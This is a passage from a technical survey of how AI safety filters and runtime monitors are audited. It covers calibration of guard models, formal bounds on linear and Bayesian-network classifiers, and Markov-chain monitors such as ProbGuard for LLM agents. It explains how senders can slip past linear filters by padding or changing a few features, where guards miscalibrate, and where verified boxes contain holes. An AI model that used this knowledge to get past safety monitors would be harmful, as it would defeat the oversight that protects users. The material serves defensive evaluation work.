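In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) avoid this problem by making the explanation part of the decision. They train a sparse autoencoder on the first layer of a small Llama model. This network re-expresses the layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which should be active at once. Of the 8,192 features, 473 were active often enough to keep, and 134 of those responded to meaningful content rather than punctuation or stock phrases. A written rule then uses these features to decide whether to block a prompt. The best rule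 blocks it if at least eight of the 134 are strongly active on the same token.

An auditor can check exactly which features triggered this rule, and those features fully explain its decision. The rule caught 78.8% of 250 disguised harmful prompts, compared with 39.2% for the smallest Llama Guard 3. But it also blocked 21.6% of 250 harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 3 blocked none. The researchers tuned the rule's settings for the best results, apparently on these same prompts, so it may perform worse on new ones.

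The features are hard to interpret. All 134 respond strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 respond to the broad category "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". The researchers also trained the autoencoder only on harmful prompts, so a feature may represent a topic such as policing without showing that a prompt is dangerous. A blocked user could learn that eight features were active on the word "account", but not what suspected harm led to the block.

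## Calibration of the scores

An auditor has to compare a filter's scores with labelled outcomes to check their calibration, because someone who follows every step of the calculation can still misread the scores. A filter may make no arithmetic mistakes and still assign a 0.98 probability of fraud to messages of which only 80% are fraudulent.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). It uses the filter's confidence, which is the probability the filter gives to its own verdict. A 0.9 probability of harm means a "harmful" verdict with a confidence of 0.9, and a 0.2 probability of harm means a "safe" verdict with a confidence of 0.8. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the tester sorts the items into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

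ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

*n*ₘ is the number of items in bin *m*, and *N* is the total. Here is an example with 100 items:

| Confidence | Items | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 70 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.076, or 7.6%. This filter is overconfident, since its average confidence is 90.6% but only 83% of its verdicts are correct.

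The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the scores are binned. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), fixed-width bins can substantially bias the ECE. In *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, Nguyen and O'Connor (2015) instead put the same number of items in each bin, because scores in language tasks tend to cluster near 0 and 1.

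A low ECE does not make a filter useful. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that scores every item at 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated and catches nothing. The Brier score also penalises this kind of failure. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting harmful as 1 and harmless as 0, and it has two parts:

Brier score = average of (*q* − *p*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

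The Brier score is the mean over all items of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where *q* is an item's score and *p* is the share of items with that score that are harmful. The first term measures calibration, and the second measures how mixed harmful and harmless items are among those with the same score. On a test set where half the items are harmful, a constant score of 0.5 gets 0 for the first term and 0.25 for the second. A perfect filter gets 0 for both.

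### Decisions that need calibrated scores

Calibration matters most when the right decision depends on the cost of each error. If *p* is the probability of harm, an operator who wants the lowest expected cost should block an item when:

*p* > cost of a wrong block / (cost of a wrong block + cost of a miss)

The threshold is 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong block, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad. A chatbot operator might want the first threshold for weapons and the second for mild insults. Sahami and colleagues set their spam threshold at 0.999 because they considered a wrong block much worse than a miss.

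For this, a filter must do more than rank items correctly. Zadrozny and Elkan's *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* gives the example of a charity that spends $0.68 on each letter asking for money. It should write to someone likely to give $10 if the probability of a gift is above 6.8%, and to someone likely to give $20 if it is above 3.4%. The charity can't decide who should get a letter just by knowing which of the two is more likely to give.

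Calibration is less important when the filter uses a single fixed threshold. The operator can measure recall and the false-positive rate on labelled items and pick a suitable threshold, even if the scores are not calibrated probabilities. The conformal thresholds in a later section are a more formal version of this procedure.

Escalation rules are more sensitive to miscalibration. Suppose an operator sends every prompt that scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to a human reviewer. An overconfident guard scores many of the prompts it misclassifies outside that range, so the reviewer never sees them.

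Combining filters can also fail when one is overconfident, because its score can dominate the average. Suppose one guard gives a prompt a 0.9 probability of harm and another gives it 0.001. Averaging their log-odds gives a probability of about 0.09. If the second guard's log-odds are always three times too large in magnitude, dividing them by three before averaging raises the result to 0.49.

### Why readable models can be miscalibrated

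Naive Bayes counts linked words as separate evidence, as the earlier example with "verify" and "account" showed. Suppose harmful and harmless messages are equally common. A message containing a word four times as frequent in harmful messages then has a 4/5, or 0.80, probability of being harmful. If "verify", "account" and "confirm" each have this ratio of 4 but always occur together, the correct probability is still 0.80. Naive Bayes multiplies the even odds by 4 three times and gets 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.985. An auditor would not find this error by checking the word counts, because the counts are correct.

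This often does no harm at a threshold of 0.5. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, point out that an estimate of 0.99 leads to the right verdict even if the true probability is 0.51. They also work out what happens when a model counts one feature twice. If that feature alone implies a probability *p* of harm and an independent feature implies *q*, the verdict should be "harmful" when *q* > 1 − *p*. With double counting, the condition becomes:

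*q* > (1 − *p*)² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

For *p* = 0.8, the two limits are 0.2 and about 0.06, so double counting changes the verdict only when *q* falls between them. Across 28 data sets, many with strongly dependent features, naive Bayes averaged 79.1% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for a decision tree.

Double counting does more damage at stricter thresholds. With a threshold of 0.9, the three linked words would block a message that has a one-in-five chance of being harmless. Double counting also distorts the ranking. A message with two independent words, each with a ratio of 4, has a correct probability of 16/17, or 0.94, yet it scores below the message with the three linked words even though it is more likely to be harmful. A correction that preserves the order of the scores cannot fix this.

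An HMM can make the same mistake over a sequence, because it treats each message as new evidence about the state. In the conversation monitor described earlier, one probing message from a new user gives an attack probability of 0.14. If a faulty connection makes the user's app resend that message three times, the probability rises to 0.43, then 0.67, then 0.80, which is just past the monitor's blocking threshold, even though the copies contain no new evidence.

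The transition table limits the error because it allows for changes in the user's state, which gives older evidence less weight. The monitor's probability stays below 0.9 however many copies arrive. The error has no such limit if an operator trains one HMM on attacks and another on ordinary conversations, then compares how well they predict a whole conversation. If correlations between messages inflate the likelihood ratio by 20% per message, 50 messages inflate the odds by a factor of about 9,100.

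Models can be overconfident or underconfident. Nguyen and O'Connor trained an HMM and a CRF to the same accuracy of about 88.7% on part-of-speech tagging. The HMM was underconfident about the tags of single words, and the CRF was overconfident. The CRF had the smaller calibration error overall and on 39 of the 47 tags. The researchers also trained two classifiers to recognise happy tweets. Naive Bayes had a calibration error of 0.105 and logistic regression 0.041, although naive Bayes had a slightly higher F1. The calibration figures are root-mean-square errors, so they are not directly comparable with ECE.

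Logistic regression has an advantage in calibration because training fits its probabilities to the labels. *Probability calibration*, a documentation page for the software library scikit-learn, describes logistic regression as well calibrated by default. Random forests tend to err in the opposite direction from naive Bayes, rarely giving probabilities near 0 or 1.

### Repairing the scores

An operator can correct a model's scores without retraining the model. Zadrozny and Elkan sorted naive Bayes scores into ten groups of equal size and replaced each score with the share of positive examples in its group. They tested this on a charity's records, in which about 5% of people gave. Writing to everyone would have earned $10,560. Choosing recipients with the original scores would have earned only $9,531, but the corrected scores would have raised that to $14,642. The correction kept the groups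 in the same order, so the gain came from more accurate probabilities.

Ten groups would be too coarse for a filter that has to find rare harm. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, only 0.1% of the items in the top tenth would be harmful even with a perfect ranking, so no corrected score could exceed 0.001.

Platt scaling replaces a score that has log-odds *z* with a smooth curve, σ(*a* × *z* + *b*), where σ is the sigmoid function and *a* and *b* are fitted to labelled data. According to *Probability Calibration Trees*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana showed in 2005 that this works well for naive Bayes. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, object that Platt scaling is designed for scores that follow a bell curve within each class. They propose a different curve, which they present as an improvement for classifiers such as naive Bayes.

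### Neural guards and overconfidence

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. By 2017, this was no longer true of the newer networks Guo and colleagues tested. On one set of images, an older five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. After a large network has learned to classify nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still improve its score on them by pushing its probabilities closer to 1. In one experiment, this phase reduced the test error rate from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse.

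Guards built from language models have similar problems. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on twelve data sets, using the label-token score. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on answers, at 11.4%. Individual results varied widely. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another.

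On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than that share. At least 21 points must therefore come from underconfidence, meaning verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. Liu and colleagues describe current guards as overconfident, but an auditor who assumed this of every guard would correct WildGuard's scores on these prompts in the wrong direction.

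Liu and colleagues also had some guards judge a blank answer. Llama Guard 3 gave this blank answer an average 62.9% probability of being safe after a harmless prompt and 16.4% after a harmful one. Its score for an answer depended heavily on the prompt, the same fault that Lenin and colleagues found in their own guard.

In September 2026, Yibo Hu (2026) released *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark that compares six general language models with four dedicated guards. It takes about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Hu measured which kind of error each model makes, how well calibrated it is, and whether its confidence helps to find its mistakes. For the last of these, he assumed that people review the half of the items with the lowest confidence, and counted the errors in the other half. These are the results for four of the general models:

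| Model | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | ECE | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Qwen and OLMo have almost the same ECE, but OLMo misses more than half of the harmful items. Human review also helps much less with OLMo, because many of its mistakes have high confidence. Llama's ECE is an average of two very different figures, 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones.

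Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six, the stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities but worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. An operator might therefore show users the stated confidence but use the token probabilities to choose items for review.

The dedicated guards flagged 3.8% to 18.7% of harmless items, compared with an average of 32.9% for the general models. Their ECE averaged about 13% on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, compared with 20.5% for the general models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were outside its intended scope. All four guards date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

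However, newer guards are not always well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard classifies text well but makes more mistakes with a confidence above 90% than a new guard, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE in the comparison, 8.75%. It scores a text by how well the text fits each class, as naive Bayes and the compression filters do, but with a neural network.

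### Temperature scaling

All six general models in *Safety-Flag* were overconfident. Hu corrected them with temperature scaling, which is Platt scaling with one adjustable number, the temperature *T*:

new score = σ(*z* / *T*)

A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. The best-fitting temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. A score of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6, so it becomes 0.85 at the lower temperature and 0.62 at the higher one. Hu chose each temperature on half the items and tested it on the other half. The ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. Gemma's went from 16.9% to 3.7%, and Llama's from 36.8% to 11.8%.

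Dividing all log-odds by the same positive number leaves the items in the same order. Log-odds of zero stay at zero, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 don't change. Llama would still flag 85% of harmless items, and reviewers would get the same items as before. But an item that scored 0.99 would fall below a threshold of 0.9 after scaling, so the operator has to choose new thresholds.

These improvements are probably close to the best case, because both halves came from the same collection. Liu and colleagues chose temperatures on one set of prompts and applied them to others. The first Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on the set used to choose its temperature, but its average over all seven prompt sets fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. For the other five guards that judge prompts, the average changed by less than one percentage point. An operator who wants calibrated scores therefore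 needs labelled items from their own traffic.

### Training a guard to predict risk

Temperature scaling adjusts a guard's scores after training. In *ProbGuard: Calibrated Safety Risk Estimation from LLM Output Distributions*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (August 2026) instead trained a guard to produce calibrated probabilities. The guard reads the beginning of a chatbot's answer and estimates the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe. An unrelated system is also called ProbGuard.

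To create the training data, the researchers stopped a chatbot after the first few tokens of an answer and had it complete the answer 16 times. A separate model judged each version, and the target probability was the fraction it judged unsafe, so four of 16 gave 0.25. The guard receives the prompt and, for each token so far, a weighted average of the 50 tokens that the chatbot was most likely to write, so it has information about what the chatbot might have written as well as what it did write.

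Huang and colleagues tested the guard with three chatbots and three sets of prompts. After ten tokens, its ECE ranged from 0.7% to 9.9% across the nine combinations, on average 71.9% lower than the best existing method's. But the target probabilities came from the researchers' own judge model, so the ECE measures agreement with that judge, which matched the existing labels on 94.3% of answers in one test. Most of the other guards were also trained to classify whether a text is harmful, not to predict how it is likely to continue.

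The choice of target probably explains much of the improvement. The researchers trained a version that received only the tokens the chatbot actually wrote. Its ECE was lower than the full version's for two of the three chatbots and higher for the third. The full version had the better Brier score for all three, so the extra information helped, but this gain was much smaller than the gap to the older guards.

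The guard also reduced the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak from 53.8% to 0.8% on one set of requests and from 37.8% to 0.7% on another. Huang and colleagues do not report how many ordinary harmless conversations the guard would block, and a guard that blocked every conversation would have reduced both rates to zero.

### When the traffic changes

Calibration on one set of traffic may not last. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration deteriorated on new kinds of data even where accuracy partly held up. The simplest change is a new base rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, imagines a filter that learned from social media posts of which 20% were unsafe, and then meets traffic in which 35% are. If safe and unsafe posts still look the same and only their proportions have changed, Bayes'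 theorem gives an exact correction:

new odds = old odds × [*b*₂ / (1 − *b*₂)] / [*b*₁ / (1 − *b*₁)]

Here *b*₁ is the old base rate and *b*₂ is the new one. In this example the odds increase by a factor of 2.15, so a score of 0.50 becomes 0.68 and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.90. The correction adds the same constant to all log-odds, so the ranking of the scores stays the same.

The correction is much larger for a guard calibrated on a balanced benchmark such as *Safety-Flag*. If one item in 10,000 is harmful in real traffic, the operator has to divide the odds of harm by 9,999. An item then needs an original score above 0.9999 to be more likely harmful than harmless. Checking the accuracy of scores that high would take tens of thousands of items with such scores, because only about one in 10,000 of them should be harmless. *Safety-Flag* has about 1,400 items, so a good ECE on it is almost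 no evidence that the scores that matter most in this traffic are accurate.

Structured models such as the conversation monitor make the correction easier, because their parameters include their assumptions about the base rate. The operator of a neural guard can add the same kind of constant to its log-odds, but has to know the base rate in the data used to calibrate the guard. In both cases, the correction works only if the scores were accurate at the old base rate. It would not remove the double counting in naive Bayes.

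Attackers also change what harmful items look like, so correcting the base rate is not enough. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* distinguishes a changed base rate from a changed mix of inputs, which needs a different correction. The usual correction for a changed mix gives more weight to old items that resemble the new traffic. It works only if similar inputs still deserve the same labels and the old data cover everything in the new traffic, so it fails for a new kind of jailbreak, which has no counterpart in the old data.

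When the data differ from the training data, the ranking of verdicts may remain more reliable than the probabilities. *CorrectGuard* (2026) describes models that estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is correct. On data sets left out of their training, even the lowest expected calibration error was 20.6%, but the models still did well at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones. An operator who can review 200 items a day could use these estimates to choose which 200 to review, but not to calculate how many of the guardrail's verdicts are wrong.

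The most direct remedy is to label some of the new traffic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites work by Li and Yang in which as few as 50 labelled examples restored most of the lost calibration. But if one item in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of containing no harmful items. The operator would have to label a larger share of the high-scoring items, then weight the results by how common each score is in the traffic. Counting the scores requires no labels. The sample also needs many low-scoring items, because attacks that evade the filter are among them.

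## Proving properties of a filter

An operator has to repeat a calibration check whenever the traffic changes, but a proof about the model holds for any traffic until someone changes the model. The difficulty of the proof depends mainly on how the model combines its evidence.

### The worst case for a linear classifier

A linear classifier adds up one contribution per feature, so changing a feature has the same effect on the score whatever happens to the others. Suppose a sender can change at most *k* features of a blocked message, and *d*ⱼ is the most that the score can fall if the sender changes feature *j*. Then:

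worst score = present score − sum of the *k* largest *d*ⱼ

If each feature records whether a word is present, the sender can lower the score by deleting a word with a positive weight or adding one with a negative weight. In both cases, *d*ⱼ is the absolute value of the weight.

Suppose a message scores 1.8 above the threshold, and the three largest decreases a sender can get by changing single features are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Changing two features lowers the score by at most 1.6, so the message stays blocked. Changing three can lower it by 2.0, which is enough to get through. If the filter has 50,000 features, an auditor can prove that no two changes work by finding the largest decreases, without testing all of the roughly 1.25 billion pairs.

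Dalvi and colleagues used the same arithmetic to find the sender's easiest disguise. A defender can apply it to every harmful message in a test set. If a filter catches 900 of 1,000 known scam messages and would still catch 640 of them whichever two changes the sender made, its worst-case recall against two changes is 64% on that set.

The limit *k* counts changes to features, but a single edit by a person may change many features. Corll's linear detector counts sequences of three to five characters. A letter in the middle of a message belongs to 12 such sequences, so replacing it removes 12 and creates 12 others. A proof that covers two feature changes would not cover one changed letter. Many word-count filters also scale their features by the length of the message. Adding a word then changes the contribution of every other word, so the simple formula no longer holds.

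No limit on *k* is realistic if senders can pad a message with as many innocent words as they like. Padding alone defeated the ordinary filter in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment. An operator can prevent padding from working by allowing only positive weights, because added words can then never lower the score. Such a filter, called monotone, can't use evidence that a message is legitimate, such as the word "Lisp" in Graham's mail.

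### Turning a classifier into a decision diagram

An auditor may also want to know whether a particular feature ever matters or which verdicts changed after retraining. Shih, Choi and Darwiche answer such questions exactly for Bayesian networks in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018). A Bayesian network is a graph of variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. In naive Bayes, the class points directly to every feature. A latent-tree classifier can have hidden variables between the class and the features, which lets related features depend on one another.

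The method replaces the probabilities with a decision diagram that always gives the same verdict as the original classifier. A reader starts at the top and follows the branch that matches the value of one feature at a time until reaching "yes" or "no".

One example is a naive Bayes classifier for university admissions with four yes-or-no features: work experience, first-time application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. It admits anyone with at least a 50% probability of admission. Across all 16 possible combinations of features, this is equivalent to admitting applicants who have both work experience and good grades, as well as first-time applicants who passed the exam and have either work experience or good grades.

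An auditor can prove that the classifier admits everyone with work experience and good grades, and can disprove the claim that earlier applications never matter. Someone with work experience, a passed exam and poor grades has a 56% probability of admission on a first application, but 12% if they have applied before.

Sixteen cases fit in a table, but the number doubles with each extra feature. To keep the diagram small, the algorithm adds one feature at a time and merges branches. Once it has fixed the values of some features, the rest form a smaller naive Bayes classifier with different starting odds. If two branches lead to smaller classifiers that give the same verdict on every remaining combination, the algorithm merges them. For example, one branch might have log-odds of −5 and another −6. If the remaining features can add at most 4 and the threshold is zero, both branches always end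 in "no".

Shih and colleagues tried this on a classifier that predicts the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, with 91.0% accuracy. There are 65,536 possible voting records, but the diagram has only 630 nodes. For one Republican, nine votes determined the prediction regardless of the other seven. No possible record had a smaller set of votes that determined the prediction. An auditor of a safety filter could look for the smallest set of features that keeps a message blocked regardless of what else the sender changes.

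*Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) introduced the method for naive Bayes and also used it to test whether two classifiers always agree and to describe where they differ. An auditor could use this comparison to establish exactly which verdicts had changed after a filter was retrained. When Sangfor retrained its neural guard, an auditor could only have looked for changes by testing examples.

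Later work extended the approach. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) used the diagrams to verify classifiers for medical diagnosis and educational assessment. *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024) compiles networks whose features can have more than two values. It uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Each diagram represents the verdicts at one threshold, so an operator who changes the threshold needs a new diagram.

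In the worst case, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of features. For *n* features with at most *b* values each, its size can grow in proportion to *b*^(*n*/2) for naive Bayes and *b*^(3*n*/4) for a latent tree. With yes-or-no features, the naive Bayes figure is about 34 million for 50 features and 10¹⁵ for 100. Actual diagrams can be much smaller, but Shih and colleagues prove that the task is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every case is unlikely.

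The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. Each number corresponds to a feature, which adds the number to the log-odds if present and subtracts it if absent. The total is zero exactly when the numbers for the present features and those for the absent features have the same sum. Reversing every feature reverses the sign of the total, so half of all inputs have a positive total unless some totals are zero. Inputs with a positive total are easy to count from a decision diagram. A method that always built the diagram quickly would therefore solve the splitting problem quickly too, which nobody knows how to do in general.

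Decision diagrams are therefore practical for some filters with a few dozen features, but probably not for one with 50,000 word weights. The linear bound still works on the larger filter because it applies to a much narrower question.

Exact compilation does not require a readable model, but the resulting diagram must be small enough to build. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) applies it to networks of two-valued units and uses the resulting diagrams to check robustness.

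### The chance of reaching an unsafe state

Naive Bayes and latent-tree classifiers judge one item at a time. For an agent that takes many steps, an auditor may want to know the probability that it ever does something unsafe. The auditor can compute this probability by modeling the agent as a Markov chain. Like an HMM, a Markov chain moves between states with fixed probabilities, but the monitor can observe the state directly.

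Suppose an agent starts in a safe state. At each step from there, it becomes risky with probability 0.1 and otherwise finishes its task. From the risky state, it becomes unsafe with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to safe. Let *h* be the probability of ever becoming unsafe:

*h*(safe) = 0.1 × *h*(risky)

*h*(risky) = 0.3 + 0.7 × *h*(safe)

Substituting one equation into the other gives *h*(safe) = 0.03 / 0.93, or about 0.032, and *h*(risky) is about 0.323. These figures include runs that move between safe and risky several times before something goes wrong. A larger chain has one equation per state, and software called a probabilistic model checker can solve them.

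An auditor can also work backwards from a target probability. To reduce the probability of harm from the safe state to 1%, the operator would have to cut the 0.3 to about 0.09.

A monitor could use these results to stop the agent whenever its probability of staying safe falls below 0.9. That probability is 0.968 in the safe state and 0.677 in the risky state, so the monitor would stop every run that became risky. In this model, no run would cause harm, but about two thirds of the stopped runs would have finished safely.

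These results are exact for the chain, but whether they hold for a real agent depends on where the probabilities came from and whether the states record everything relevant.

### ProbGuard

In *ProbGuard: Proactive Runtime Monitoring for LLM Agent Safety via Probabilistic Prediction*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) learn such a chain from recordings of an agent's behaviour. Their monitor is unrelated to the guard of the same name that Huang and colleagues trained to give calibrated probabilities.

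Designers first write predicates, which are statements that are true or false at each moment. One household example uses three: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the agent has been away for longer than a set time. Each combination of true and false values is a state. The designers label the unsafe states and remove states and transitions that cannot happen. For example, a car that has crashed cannot then reach its destination.

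ProbGuard then counts how often the recorded agent moved from one state to another. In the household chain, the probability that an agent in the kitchen turns on the stove at the next step is 31/184, or about 17%. To avoid treating a rare transition as impossible, the method adds one to the count of every permitted transition:

estimated probability = (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ)

*n*ᵢⱼ is the number of moves from state *i* to state *j*, *n*ᵢ is the total number of moves from state *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the number of permitted next states. If the agent left a state 30 times and never moved to the unsafe state, and three next states are permitted, the estimate for the unsafe move is 1/33, or about 3%.

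While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the agent, given its current state, will stay safe. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt that names the rule at risk and gives the evidence. A higher threshold makes ProbGuard stricter.

#### How much data the guarantee needs

Wang and colleagues adapt an existing bound on the number of observations. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chain's estimate of staying safe is within ε of the true value. Each state needs:

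*n*ᵢ ≥ (1.1 × *B*)² × (2 / ε²) × ln(2*N* / δ) × [1/4 − (maxⱼ |1/2 − *n*ᵢⱼ/*n*ᵢ| − 2ε/3)²]

*N* is the number of states, and *B* measures how strongly errors in the transition probabilities affect the final answer. The term in square brackets is at most 1/4. With four states, *B* = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 307 observations per state are enough. The bound grows with *B*², so *B* = 10 raises this to about 31,000.

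For the household chains, *B* ranged from 1 to 481, and the guarantee would require between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs. For the driving chains, *B* was 10 million or more, because a car stays in the same state for over 99.9% of steps. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using the raw counts for driving, without adding one to each. This requires only 185 to 1,016 runs, but it assigns zero probability to any transition missing from the recordings. The guarantee also covers only the probability that the monitor checks.

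The experiments used 30 runs per scenario or task, too few for the guarantee to apply to the tested chains. If something dangerous happens in one run in 20, 30 runs have a 21% chance of containing no example of it. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's future depends only on its current state. If the predicates omit something relevant, such as an instruction the agent received earlier, more recordings will not correct the error.

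#### Driving and household results

The driving tests used Apollo, a simulator whose driving software combines neural networks with hand-written logic. Some traffic rules have deadlines, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light, so the researchers added a countdown to the chain's states. They compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close the car is to breaking a rule. The table gives the average warning before a violation, in seconds:

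| Rule | ProbGuard, threshold 0.3 | ProbGuard, 0.5 | ProbGuard, 0.7 | REDriver, strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop for a red light (scenario 2) | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| Avoid a collision (scenario 3) | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Stop for a red light (scenario 4) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Stop for a red light (scenario 5) | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
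| Avoid a collision (scenario 6) | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% | not reported |

ProbGuard warned before every violation, but its earliest warnings came at a threshold where it also raised an alarm on every safe run. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but some warnings came too late to use. In one red-light scenario, it warned 0.01 seconds before the violation, while the calculation takes about 0.1 seconds. At the same threshold, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two.

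Wang and colleagues call ProbGuard's probabilities well calibrated, but do not compare them with how often violations occurred. The false alarms at the 0.5 threshold are a reason to doubt the claim, because the monitor assigned a violation a probability above 0.5 in three quarters of the safe runs.

The household agent used the language model GPT-4o-mini in a simulated home:

| Monitor's response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
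|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65% and preserved about 80% of completed tasks. Stopping the agent at the same threshold was safer but left it with little usefulness. The theory does not guarantee these test results. The chain describes an agent that receives no warnings, so it cannot predict how the agent will respond to one.

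#### Without hand-written predicates

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tested how much ProbGuard depends on its predicates. They reimplemented it for coding and customer-service agents, using each kind of activity, such as a particular tool call, as a state, and had it predict which runs would fail. They tried 20 settings on each of five data sets and kept the best result. ProbGuard's AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.72, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

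Their own method scored between 0.70 and 0.94. They attribute this to its more meaningful states, but it also has one state per activity, plus a starting state. The extra features it measures in each state probably explain more of the gap. The comparison also concerns failed tasks, whereas Wang and colleagues designed ProbGuard to predict specific safety violations. Still, the low scores suggest that much of ProbGuard's strength comes from what people write into the predicates.

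### The last layer of a neural guard

A neural guard has no short list of states to check. Exact solvers are too slow for large transformers, and faster methods approximate each layer, so their errors build up until the result is too imprecise to use. Text also makes it harder to choose what to prove. With an image classifier, researchers can try to prove that no tiny change to the pixels alters the verdict, but there is no equally natural set of tiny changes to a sentence.

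Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid both problems by verifying only the guard's last layer, a logistic regression on the transformer's activations. The researchers collect the activations for known harmful prompts and draw a box around them, with a lower limit *l*ᵢ and an upper limit *u*ᵢ for each dimension. The lowest log-odds anywhere in the box are:

*z*_min = Σᵢ min(*w*ᵢ × *l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ) + *b*

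This is the linear bound again, with a range for each feature instead of a limit on how many can change. Suppose there are two activations, one with a weight of 2 and a range of 1 to 3, and the other with a weight of −1 and a range of 0 to 4. If *b* is zero, the minimum score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which corresponds to a probability of harm of 0.12. If this minimum were above the threshold, the guard would block every point in the box.

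Kezins and colleagues fine-tuned three guards, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, to detect toxic content. They built boxes from 10,000 harmful examples, rotating the axes to make each box fit more tightly. They tried one large box for each guard and also several smaller boxes around clusters of similar examples. Every version contained a hole, meaning a point that the guard would let through.

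For the single boxes, running the guards on the harmful examples used to build them would have revealed the same failures without a proof. Some of those examples scored far below the thresholds, with minimum scores of 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama.

A hole may also be the correct verdict, because a box can contain harmless examples. The GPT-2 box contained 83% of the harmful test examples but also at least 44% of the harmless ones, and a guard that satisfied the specification would have to block all of these. Llama's box contained only 23% of the harmful test examples.

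#### Coverage instead of a full guarantee

The researchers also described harmful activations with a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The last layer turns each cloud *c* into an ordinary bell curve of log-odds, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c. They can then calculate the share of the mixture above a threshold τ:

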